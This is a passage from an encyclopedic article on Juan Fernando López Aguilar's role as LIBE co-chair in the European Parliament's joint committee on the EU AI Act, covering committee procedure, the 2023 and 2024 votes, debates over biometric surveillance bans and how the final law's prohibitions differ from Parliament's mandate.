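# Juan Fernando López Aguilar and the joint committee votes on the EU AI Act

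## The joint committee and the powers of its chairs

Juan Fernando López Aguilar is a Spanish Socialist politician and professor of constitutional law. He chaired the European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) from 2019 to 2024. As its chair, he co-chaired the joint committee that wrote Parliament's version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. His co-chair was Anna Cavazzini, a German Green who headed the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). López Aguilar was Spain's minister of justice from 2004 to 2007. He entered the European Parliament in 2009 and first chaired LIBE from that year until 2014.

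EU laws normally start as a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then work out their own amendments, and both must approve an identical text before it becomes law. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the harm they might do. Ylva Johansson, then commissioner for home affairs, told members of Parliament that October, "The higher the risk, the stricter the rules" (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2021). A handful of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, would be banned. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sifts job applicants or helps police profile suspects, would have to meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight in order to sell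 them. Chatbots would be subject to a disclosure requirement, while most other software would face no new requirements.

Remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces on camera, fell into two risk tiers. The Commission proposed banning police from using it live in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and classed other uses as high-risk. Much of the later argument about fundamental rights concerned the exceptions to the ban.

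### How LIBE came to share the bill

Most of the proposal was product-safety law for the single market, which IMCO handles. It also set limits on how police, border guards and courts could use AI, and LIBE is responsible for legislation on policing, borders and personal data. IMCO was at first meant to lead alone, but several committees objected. The news service Table.Media reported in *AI regulation* (2021) that Parliament had still not begun its negotiations on the proposal in mid-October 2021, almost six months after the Commission adopted it.

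The Rules of Procedure of the European Parliament (2023) set short deadlines for settling such disputes. Committees that both claim a bill have four weeks from the announcement of its referral to take the matter to the Conference of Committee Chairs, which recommends a solution. The Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, then has six weeks to decide, and if it does not, the recommendation stands. The dispute over the AI Act lasted seven months by Table.Media's count. On 1 December 2021, the group leaders split the lead between IMCO and LIBE and gave the committees for industry and for culture an advisory role. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) uses the delay as its opening example. The same dispute broke out again in 2025 over a package of amendments to the Act, and again ended with IMCO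 and LIBE in joint charge, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*.

The group leaders could have given LIBE a weaker role. Under Rule 56, a committee only gives an opinion. The lead committee votes on its amendments and may reject them all, and the advising committee cannot take them to the plenary, the sitting of all members. Under Rule 57, the lead committee must accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote where they concern matters that belong to the associated committee alone. But someone must then decide which articles belong to which committee, and that would have been hard in the AI Act. A face-recognition camera, for example, could be treated as a product or as a police power. Rule 58, the joint committee procedure, exists for bills of this sort. The Conference of Presidents may apply it where a matter falls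 "indissociably within the competences of several committees" and the question is of major importance.

Members had already adopted nearly the same wording for the joint committee procedure in June 2011, as the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedures, Rule 51* (2011) records.

### One draft, one vote

Each committee has a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report on a bill. Under Rule 58, the two rapporteurs must produce a single draft, which the committees examine in joint meetings and vote on together, "under the joint chairmanship of the committee Chairs". On any other business, committees may hold joint discussions but may not make joint decisions.

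The joint committee counts the votes of LIBE and IMCO members together. *Results of roll-call votes* (European Parliament, 2023) lists the members who voted on the committee's report on 11 May 2023 by political group, not by committee, and both chairs have one vote each, like every other member. Rule 58 does not require a majority within each committee. LIBE's members could therefore in principle lose a vote on police use of AI to a majority that relied on IMCO members, and IMCO's members could lose a vote on product rules in the same way.

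The strictest clause lets the two committees use the rights of a "committee responsible" only when they act jointly, at every stage. The committee responsible decides, by a majority of its members, whether to open talks with the Council on the basis of its report. It then decides, by a majority of the votes cast, whether to approve the resulting deal, as IMCO and LIBE did on 13 February 2024. Neither IMCO nor López Aguilar's LIBE could take either decision alone. If they had disagreed over how to open or run the talks, the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs would have set the arrangements.

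### Chair and rapporteur

The rapporteurs for the AI Act were Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for LIBE. Committee chairs do not choose rapporteurs. According to the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020), the coordinators, who are the groups' lead members in each committee, usually decide which group gets a report, and that group names the rapporteur. The rapporteur is the first member to propose amendments to the Commission's text. Other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the file, and most of the bargaining over wording happens between them and the rapporteur, often in meetings before the committee votes. The rapporteur then presents the report to the plenary and leads Parliament's side in the talks with the Council. López Aguilar had been rapporteur on fundamental rights in Poland in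 2020 and on the EU's COVID-19 certificates in 2021, but he did not have that role on the AI Act.

López Aguilar's powers as a chair were procedural. The chair convenes the committee and submits a draft agenda, which the members then adopt or change. The chair also runs the coordinators' meetings, sets the deadline for amendments on a proposal from the rapporteur, and invites the Commission and the Council to speak. During votes, the chair has authority over the procedure, can order an electronic count in place of a show of hands, and rules on whether amendments are admissible. The power over admissibility matters most, since members never vote on an amendment that the chair has ruled out. The chair is supposed to apply only formal tests, such as whether an amendment bears on the text it would change, and not to judge whether it is a good idea. Under the European Parliament's rules, the chair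 may also delete the rapporteur's explanatory statement if it does not accord with what the committee adopted.

López Aguilar and Cavazzini opened the first joint meeting together on 25 January 2022 and both made introductory remarks, according to the Finnish version of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022). The minutes do not record what they said. The press release announcing that meeting, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), included statements from Benifei and Tudorache but none from the chairs. On 21 March, López Aguilar presided with an IMCO vice-chair, Maria Grapini, in Cavazzini's place, according to the minutes of the European Parliament (2022). On 26 October, the joint committee met for 46 minutes, mainly to discuss compromise amendments. Eight members, starting with Tudorache, and a Commission official spoke about the amendments.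 López Aguilar then "thanked the speakers and closed the debate", according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022).

In talks with the Council, the roles of rapporteur and committee chair are harder to tell apart. These talks, called trilogues because the Commission also attends, are closed meetings at which negotiators settle the final text. The rapporteur *leads* Parliament's team, while the chair, or a vice-chair designated by the chair, *presides over* it. Whoever presides over the team usually also chairs the trilogue when it meets on Parliament's premises, and the Council's presidency does so on the Council's. The European Parliament's handbook adds that the chair may concentrate on "more horizontal issues", meaning those that cut across many laws, while the rapporteur defends Parliament's position on the bill at hand. Both report back to the committee after each round. Where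 two committees share a bill, their chairs should agree in advance how they will cooperate throughout the negotiations. A chair therefore has a right to speak in trilogues and some control over the order of business, but the rules don't determine how much influence this brings, which depends on the person and the bill.

When Parliament and the Council reach a deal before Parliament has finished its first reading, as happened with the AI Act, the chair of Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, confirms it in an official letter to the chair of the committee responsible. A committee chair writes to the Council only when the deal comes after Parliament's first reading, and then promises to recommend the Council's text to the plenary. López Aguilar and Cavazzini therefore received the letter for the AI Act rather than sending one. The lawyers and translators who finalise a text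 usually count their eight weeks from the date of the Coreper letter, but the committee approves the deal by vote, and its chair's receipt of the letter does not count as approval.

A chair could not write the draft, choose who wrote it, open negotiations, or accept their result. López Aguilar had at most one vote on each of these matters.

### What LIBE had already asked for

LIBE had already taken a position on AI in policing and criminal justice while the committees were still arguing over who should lead on the bill. It did so in an own-initiative report by the Bulgarian Socialist Petar Vitanov. Such reports state Parliament's opinion but do not change the law. The committee passed the report by 36 votes to 24, and the plenary adopted it on 6 October 2021 by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its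 use by the police* (2021). Leaving abstentions aside, 60 per cent voted in favour both times, so LIBE's position on this subject was in line with that of the plenary.

Its standard was the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. Members cited ten of the Charter's articles at the start of the European Parliament's text, including those on private life, personal data, freedom of assembly, non-discrimination and the right to a fair trial. Invoking the Charter is a legal claim as well as a political one, because the Court of Justice can strike down an EU law that breaches it. In 2014 the court struck down the directive that made telephone companies store everybody's call records. Lawmakers may limit most Charter rights if they do so by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and go no further than is necessary and proportionate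 for a legitimate aim. People who agree on the Charter can still disagree about whether a particular police camera meets those conditions.

Members called for a permanent ban on the automated recognition of people in public spaces, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021). For police facial recognition systems more generally, they wanted a moratorium, which lawmakers could later lift. A statement in PSC Europe's *Parliament votes against the use of AI for biometric surveillance* calls this the first such demand. Some members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, but the plenary rejected the attempt, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*.

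The debate two days before the final vote, recorded in the European Parliament's verbatim report, already included most of the arguments over the AI Act. Vitanov argued that these systems' errors fall on the poor and on immigrants, and that people may stop going to demonstrations if cameras can identify them in a crowd. Johansson responded by citing the murder of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries that summer, when police used smart cameras to catch the suspects within the hour. That example strongly supported smart cameras but not facial recognition, since the police were looking for a car and had part of its number plate. The EPP's speakers did not defend unlimited use. Javier Zarzalejos, who would succeed López Aguilar as chair of LIBE in 2024, opposed absolute bans but wanted a judge to authorise use beforehand.

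The camps also did not split by committee. Marcel Kolaja, who spoke for IMCO, backed the ban as firmly as anyone from LIBE. Benifei wanted to remove all the exceptions for live identification from the Commission's proposal. Tudorache also rejected mass surveillance, but said police should have the best tools available.

López Aguilar neither spoke in the debate nor submitted a written statement. Ibán García del Blanco was the Spanish Socialist who spoke, and he praised the report as a middle way. López Aguilar's silence shows little, because the rapporteur presents a report to the plenary, and Vitanov did so. LIBE's majority, and then Parliament's, demanded a ban, but the debate gives no basis for attributing that demand to López Aguilar as LIBE's chair.

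## May and June 2023: Parliament adopts its negotiating position

On 11 May 2023, IMCO and LIBE voted on the report by Benifei and Tudorache. If the plenary approved it, the report would become Parliament's negotiating mandate, the amended bill that its negotiators defend in talks with the Council. The procedure sheet at the end of the European Parliament's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2023) lists only five joint meetings at which the committees debated the bill, all in 2022. Most of the work took place between the groups' negotiators. In the plenary debate of 13 June, Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said they had about 3,300 amendments to reconcile, and Kim Van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, spoke of a year and a half and hundreds of hours at the table. The European Parliament's *Législation sur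 l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) is the verbatim record of that debate.

### The committee vote of 11 May

The joint committee adopted the report by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Parliament's press office announced 84 votes in favour that day in *AI Act*, and Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* gives the same figure. Neither explains the extra vote. The figure of 83 is better supported, because the European Parliament's roll call lists every vote by name and the printed report has the same list.

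| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew (liberals) | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID, far right) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 7 | 12 |

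López Aguilar and Cavazzini both voted in favour, as did every other member of their groups who took part. The margin was 76, so neither chair's vote affected the result.

The opponents had little in common. Members of The Left thought the text too weak. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member who voted against, objected that software for screening job applicants, deciding on dismissals or controlling access to education would not automatically count as high-risk, and that employers could still use AI to monitor staff without consent. Her German colleague Cornelia Ernst wanted a complete ban on facial recognition, including searches of recorded footage, and refused to support any law that helped "perfect" human rights violations at the EU's external borders.

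Most of the centrist and right-wing members who voted against the text or abstained thought it too strict. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who voted against, wanted police to be able to use live recognition to stop terrorist attacks and kidnappings. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative who also voted against, wrote that British regulation cost a tenth as much and kept to principles such as fairness, while the EU went into details such as employees' AI literacy. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal who abstained, would have allowed live facial recognition for especially serious crimes with a court's permission. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal who also abstained, compared AI to a hammer, which nobody bans just because people sometimes hit their fingers with it. Anders Vistisen, a Danish member of ID, worried instead that strict rules push technology companies into censoring their users. All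 these members gave their reasons in the June debate, a month after the committee vote, so their motives in May may have differed somewhat.

Members were more divided over facial recognition than over the report as a whole. The EPP had asked for a separate vote on the ban on biometric identification, and the rapporteurs told Agence Europe that the vote could be close. Members kept the ban by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. Some of the abstentions must have come from other groups, since only 29 EPP members took part in the final vote. Most of the EPP then voted for the report, including the ban.

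### What the mandate added on fundamental rights

Parliament removed the exceptions from the Commission's ban on live biometric identification in public places, and extended the ban from the police to everyone. Its text would also have banned:

- biometric identification from recordings, except to prosecute a serious crime and with a judge's authorisation;
- predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour;
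- emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education;
- the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics such as race, religion or political orientation.

Recordings have an exception because searching existing footage leaves time to ask a judge, whereas a live system compares every passer-by with a list of wanted faces as they walk past.

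Parliament added a fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems. Before using such a system, companies and public authorities would have to assess how it might affect people's rights in the setting where they meant to use it. Benifei presented this as an extra safeguard for vulnerable groups. It also filled a gap in the Commission's approach, which put most of the requirements on the maker, even though the maker of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, cannot know how every customer will use it.

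Parliament's position would give new rights to people affected by AI. According to the European Parliament's summary, anyone who thought that an AI system relating to them broke the rules could complain to a national authority, and people could demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system if it significantly affected their rights. Benifei told the plenary that Parliament had also added rights to go to court and to collective representation, and that employers would have to discuss AI with trade unions and inform the workers concerned.

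Parliament also added to the list of high-risk uses software that helps decide who can get health or life insurance, monitors students during exams or is meant to influence voters, along with the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms. Separate rules would require providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights.

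The digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed most of this in *Big wins, but gaps remain*, published after the committee vote. It praised the bans, the impact assessments (which public authorities would have to publish), and the public database where those authorities would have to register the high-risk systems they used. Its main objection concerned Article 6, which sets out what counts as high-risk. The committees had added an exemption based on self-assessment, which Access Now feared would turn the Act into self-regulation. Konečná's complaint about hiring software was much the same. The objection is serious because the impact assessment and the right to an explanation apply only to high-risk systems, so a company that assessed its own product as not high-risk would avoid both.

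Access Now also found the text too weak on migration. It wanted bans on automated risk assessments of migrants and on predictive systems used to curb migration, as well as a shorter grace period for the EU's migration databases.

### López Aguilar's speech of 13 June

López Aguilar spoke about the mandate when the plenary debated it on 13 June, though he was not on the list of speakers. Vitanov spoke on behalf of the S&D group, and García del Blanco also had a slot. López Aguilar was the fifth of eight speakers in the "catch the eye" round, near the end of the debate, when members who are not on the list can ask for a short turn. The record identifies him as an S&D member and does not mention his office. Cavazzini did not speak.

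He nevertheless talked about LIBE's work. He told Vestager that Parliament was approving "nothing less than a European law on artificial intelligence", which he called one of the great goals of the parliamentary term. He said AI was going to "stalk us for the rest of our lives", and that LIBE had aimed in its report to make it compatible with the Charter, both legally and ethically. He said LIBE had therefore prohibited uses such as predictive systems in policing and the courts, "indiscriminate" biometric recognition before any crime has been committed, and discriminatory uses incompatible with the Charter's guarantees of equality and non-discrimination.

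López Aguilar said the law would put the EU at the forefront of an unstoppable technological development. He conceded that legislation would probably "always arrive a little late" for such dizzying developments, but said the law showed the world that the EU was firmly determined to control the AI agenda.

The distinction between ethics and law is the most substantial point in the speech. Parliament had already adopted a text on the ethics of AI in 2020, as García del Blanco, its rapporteur, reminded the chamber that day. An ethical principle may persuade a company or a police force, but the people affected cannot enforce it, whereas a prohibition in an EU regulation is legally binding on companies and police forces. López Aguilar did not develop the legal argument further. He named only equality and non-discrimination among the Charter's guarantees and left out private life and personal data,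 although much of the case against facial recognition is based on them.

López Aguilar also described the biometric ban more narrowly than Parliament's text did. The text prohibited all live identification in public places, including a search for one known suspect after a crime. Someone who objected only to indiscriminate recognition before any crime could accept such a search, and the EPP was asking to allow it that week. The difference may not mean much, since the speech was very short and he did not mention the EPP's amendments. He also credited the prohibitions to LIBE alone, although the negotiators had worked for both committees and IMCO's members had voted on the same report.

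### The EPP's amendments

After losing in committee, the EPP tabled plenary amendments before the 7 June deadline to bring back exceptions to the ban on live identification. These would let police use live facial recognition to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find people suspected of serious crimes. Accounts of the exception for suspects differ. According to The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023), it covers crimes that carry a sentence of at least three years. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) describes it as covering criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. The accounts probably differ because the Commission's proposal had combined a three-year threshold with the list of offences in the law on those warrants.

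Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, argued that Parliament should discuss using AI to protect citizens as well as protecting them from it. "When a child goes missing, every second counts," he said. Of the abducted children who do not survive, he said, 76 per cent die within the first three hours. The figure is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not show that live cameras would find the child in time, and Lenaers gave no example where they had.

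Zarzalejos complained that opponents brought up China whenever anyone raised a legitimate concern about security. He said the discussion was about specific exceptions in European states under the rule of law, not about China or Russia. Pilar del Castillo Vera, another Spanish member of the EPP, would have required a judge's authorisation and a time limit in each case.

Vitanov thought that the amendments would weaken the committees' agreement until the bans were "meaningless". He told a story about a Pentagon project in which an AI system failed to detect any of eight soldiers, some of whom had somersaulted past it or hidden under cardboard boxes. He concluded that people who want to hide will always find a way, and that the innocent will suffer. The story doesn't quite address Lenaers's example, because the soldiers were hiding from a system that looked for human figures, not for particular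 faces, and a lost child is usually not trying to hide. Vitanov's stronger argument was that flawed technology is flawed "no matter who uses it". That answers Zarzalejos, since the rule of law does not make a camera better at telling people apart.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens group, raised the objection that seems hardest to answer. He pointed out that courts are looking for thousands of people at any given time, so the supposed exceptions were a sham. A live system can find one of them only by scanning everybody who passes, and with thousands of names on the list, the police would never have to switch it off. His argument is stronger against the exception for suspects than against the one for missing children, because a search for one child ends when the police find the child.

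Benifei answered that the committees' text already let the police search recordings after a crime, with a judge's approval, and that live cameras had no proven benefit for people's safety. His answer covers an abduction, which is a serious crime, though the police would first need both the approval and the footage. The text offered the police nothing comparable for finding a child who had wandered off or preventing an attack. On such cases, the two sides disagreed about how much risk to accept in order to keep live recognition out of public places altogether.

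Much of the anger was about how the EPP had acted. The group had already obtained the exception for recordings as a compromise, so its new amendments came as a surprise, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. That article dates the compromise to after the committee vote, but the press release of 11 May already lists the exception. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reported that the law's negotiators thought the EPP had broken an agreement to add only what they had discussed. *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), by the network of campaign groups European Digital Rights (EDRi), also states that members from all seven political groups had agreed to the deal.

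According to The European Conservative, a partisan magazine, the EPP claimed it had kept the freedom to propose changes, and other groups disputed this. In the debate, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked Andreas Schwab whether it was right for the EPP to stab its own negotiators in the back. Schwab, who had abstained in committee, replied that the group had been open from the beginning about wanting separate votes on missing children and terrorism. The separate vote on 11 May supports his claim, but it doesn't show whether the group had promised to accept the result. Deirdre Clune, who had negotiated for the EPP, did not mention the amendments when she spoke for the group.

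### The plenary vote of 14 June

The plenary rejected all of the EPP's amendments on live identification. The exception for missing people failed by 300 votes to 268, according to The Irish Times. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report that members voted 335 to 235 to keep the ban. The EPP also proposed a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, to say that benefits such as children's safety could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. Members rejected it by 327 votes to 233.

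Excluding abstentions, 59 per cent voted to keep the ban. Vitanov's non-binding report of October 2021 had won 60 per cent, although that vote covered much more than facial recognition. Opinion in Parliament seems to have moved very little in twenty months, even though ChatGPT was released in between. But the ban was now part of a mandate that Parliament's negotiators had to defend.

Members then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Benifei said in Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* that a very large majority of the EPP had voted for it and that he expected the group to be constructive from then on. He was more critical when speaking to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso: "It’s better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face."

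Campaigners were pleased with the bans but wanted more. Amnesty International (2023) called for the final law to ban the development, sale and export of mass surveillance technology as well as its use, and said no safeguard could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights. On that view, even Parliament's exception for recordings went too far. Access Now again raised migration, writing in the full headline of *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) that dangerous surveillance was banned, "but not for migrant people at the borders". The trade association Digital Europe worried about two additional assessments companies would have to carry out, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

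The member states' governments had included exceptions for live recognition in their own position in late 2022, and the final law also contains them. After the vote, Tudorache asked the plenary to send the bill back for negotiations with the Council. "In fact, we start tonight," he said, according to the European Parliament's *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023). Members agreed, and the first trilogue opened that evening.

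## December 2023 to March 2024: the committees endorse the agreed text

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the content of the AI Act on 8 December 2023, two days after the last trilogue began. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, told the plenary in March that the trilogue had lasted 38 hours, longer than any before it. Spain held the Council's presidency, so Carme Artigas, its secretary of state for digitalisation, negotiated for the governments. She, Breton, Benifei and Tudorache held a joint press conference afterwards, according to the European Parliament's announcement of the deal. As a committee chair, López Aguilar was entitled to preside over Parliament's team, but none of the negotiators who recalled the session in the March debate mentioned him.

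The deal kept the Commission's tiers of risk and most of Parliament's bans, though it narrowed several. Parliament also got its fundamental rights impact assessment and binding rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, while the governments kept their police exceptions for live facial recognition. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said in the European Parliament's debate of 12 March 2024 that Parliament could not get the member states to accept a ban on live biometric surveillance but had put important legal hurdles in the way of such surveillance.

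The member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 2 February 2024. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France and Germany had argued in the preceding weeks for looser requirements on some points, including the most powerful models. According to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024), the ambassadors also authorised their chair to write to Parliament. In that letter, dated the same day, the chair promised that the Council would approve the text if Parliament adopted it. There was no equivalent commitment for López Aguilar and Cavazzini to sign at this stage.

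### The committee vote of 13 February

The joint committee approved the deal on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The European Parliament's draft agenda, *Proyecto de orden del día* (2024), set aside half an hour from 9.30 for this vote alone. Parliament's press office announced the result at 9.46.

The vote could be quick because members had only one decision to make. Under Rule 74(4) of the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023), the committee responsible accepts or rejects a provisional agreement in a single vote. Governments have already accepted the wording by then, and any amendment would reopen negotiations with them. In May 2023, members could still change the draft, and they had voted separately on the biometric ban. In February 2024, a member who wanted to restore that ban could only vote against the whole Act, including the bans that remained in it. The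 chairs, López Aguilar and Cavazzini, also had less to do because there were no amendments to rule on.

The share of votes in favour was almost the same as in May 2023, but members may not have liked the two texts equally. European elections were due in June, so rejecting this text would probably have meant no AI Act before the next Parliament.

Clark (2024), in *EU’s AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*, and Baccini (2024), in *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, both report that Cavazzini was the chair who spoke of an "overwhelming majority", and neither quotes López Aguilar. It is unclear who presided. The agenda lists no presiding chair, and Cavazzini's remark does not show that she presided alone, because she and López Aguilar had presided together at the joint meeting of October 2022 and may have done so again.

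### López Aguilar's statements of March 2024

López Aguilar's known remarks on the final text come from two occasions shortly before the plenary vote. The first was a forum in the Parliament building in Brussels on legal guarantees for applying the Act, which The Diplomat in Spain reported on 8 March. The Spanish outlets Aquí Europa and Canal Europa organised the forum, where López Aguilar, as chair of LIBE, said that the Act significantly affected rights, including the right to honour, personal dignity and the confidentiality of communications. He said his committee had therefore argued for banning uses such as mass biometric recognition.

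The Charter protects dignity and private communications. It does not mention a right to honour by name, but the Spanish constitution guarantees one in the same article as the secrecy of communications, so López Aguilar, a professor of constitutional law, may have been thinking of the Spanish list. He also said that Parliament's task was to impose obligations on the technology giants, with dissuasive penalties where necessary. As in his June 2023 speech, he accepted that legislation always lags behind reality, and he added that lawmakers had a duty to follow closely and respond.

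The second occasion was the plenary debate of 12 March. López Aguilar again spoke in the "catch the eye" round, as an S&D member and without mentioning his office. He was one of five members called, and an Irish member who had waited through the whole debate complained bitterly about being left out. López Aguilar said that the EU had set itself an "extremely difficult" objective, as the negotiations and the technology giants' "preventive attacks" proved. He then went through the law:

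- prohibited uses "such as indiscriminate biometric recognition or predictive policing";
- high-risk uses, which he defined as "all those that affect fundamental rights", with a duty to assess the impact on those rights;
- a ban on undisclosed deepfakes, and protection for copyright holders against generative AI;
- a European AI Office, which he hoped would be the first step towards an agency able to enforce the law against the giants with penalties.

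He said nothing about the exceptions for the police, which were the main subject of several other speeches. His remarks on transparency were broadly accurate. The Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions. It also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training material. His remarks on prohibited and high-risk uses need more qualification.

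### The bans in the mandate and in the law

| Practice | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | AI Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | Ban for everyone | Ban for law enforcement only, with exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation | High-risk; authorisation for most police searches for a suspect |
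| Predictive policing | Ban on predictions from profiling, location or past offences | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from a profile or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Ban | Ban, with an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
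| Untargeted collection of face images for databases | Ban | Ban |

Article 5, which contains the Act's bans, lets the police use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in sixteen kinds of serious crime. These exceptions are close to the Commission's 2021 proposal, with more safeguards, and to what the EPP had failed to get through the plenary in June 2023. The ban on live identification no longer applies to private operators. A stadium that scans visitors' faces must comply with data protection law, which is strict about biometric data, and with the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

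In June 2023 López Aguilar had described the ban as one on "indiscriminate" recognition, which was narrower than the mandate. The word suits the final law better, but its accuracy depends on whether it refers to the choice of target or to the people scanned. The police may no longer run live recognition without a specific target and purpose, so Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green, could reasonably tell the plenary that the law ruled out indiscriminate mass surveillance. Patrick Breyer, from the same group, described the system as "one wanted, everyone watched", and the Act does allow the police to scan everyone in a station to find one person. If the scanning itself interferes with private life, as Breyer thinks, the safeguards make that interference less frequent but do not reduce it in any given search.

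López Aguilar's claim about predictive policing was too broad. The Act bans software that uses only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. Such a profile might include their nationality, their debts and the car they drive. The Act allows software that supports an officer's own assessment of someone already linked to a crime by verifiable facts. The ban does not cover predictions about places, such as a map of the streets where burglaries are likely, though Parliament had wanted to include them. In June, López Aguilar had also mentioned predictive systems in the courts. The ban covers courts that rely solely on a profile to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but the Act classes software that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk and permits it.

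Fabio Massimo Castaldo, an Italian liberal, also left out the qualifications when he told the plenary that the Act banned biometric facial recognition and emotion recognition. Kim Van Sparrentak was more careful, saying that nobody would again be classed as a criminal "purely based on a calculation". A month earlier, the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote had included the word "solely".

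Parliament had wanted to ban police and border authorities from using emotion recognition, which López Aguilar did not name in either plenary speech. The final law gave these authorities a great deal by allowing them to use it, though it treats the software as high-risk. Breyer warned of officials whose "unscientific" algorithms accuse truthful people of lying. High-risk status means that the provider must test and document the system and that somebody must oversee its use, but these safeguards do not help much if facial expressions are a poor guide to whether a person is lying.

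The rules on searching recordings, in Article 26, are looser than some accounts of the deal suggested. The adopted article lets police search for people suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, whereas Baccini wrote that the offence had to be serious. The police need authorisation from a judge or from an administrative body whose decisions a court can review, and they may ask for it up to 48 hours after starting. They do not need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence, so a detective with a picture of a thief can often search for a name without authorisation. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

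### Searching a station for a terrorism suspect

Suppose the police suspect a man of planting a bomb, believe he is still in the city, and want to compare his photograph with the live camera feeds from its main railway station.

Under Parliament's mandate, they could not use real-time identification to find the man. They could search the station's recordings with a judge's authorisation, since terrorism is a serious crime, but the recordings would show only where he had been. They also could not avoid the ban by delaying the feed for a minute, because "real-time" identification includes short delays.

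Under the adopted law, they can search the live feeds if several conditions are met:

1. Their country must have passed a law that allows such searches. Without one, the ban applies in full, so the answer can differ on the two sides of a border.
2. The offence must be on the Act's list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Terrorism is on the list.
3. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public. In an emergency, they can register it later.
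4. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve the search, within limits of time and place. In an emergency, the police can start first and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the results.

The police must then report the search to the national market surveillance and data protection authorities. If the software finds a match, the police may not take a decision that harms the man legally based on that match alone, so an officer has to check that it is him.

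These are real obstacles, and they go well beyond the Commission's first draft, but the emergency procedure is their weak point. A hunt for a bomber will nearly always be urgent, so in the cases the exception exists for, a judge may not hear of the search until it is over.

Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever body uses them. Parliament's mandate had excluded only military systems. If the intelligence service ran the same search of the same station purely for national security, none of the four conditions would apply, though national law and the European Convention on Human Rights still would. A police force could not avoid the Act merely by calling an ordinary criminal investigation a matter of national security, but the two are hard to distinguish in a terrorism case, and the authorities are the first to decide which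 it is. Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independent, told the plenary that Spain had already spied on Catalans with the Pegasus spyware, and asked how anyone could believe that the exceptions had been included in good faith. López Aguilar did not mention the national security exclusion in his speech, and the report on the Brussels forum attributes no comment on it to him.

### Impact assessments, complaints and explanations

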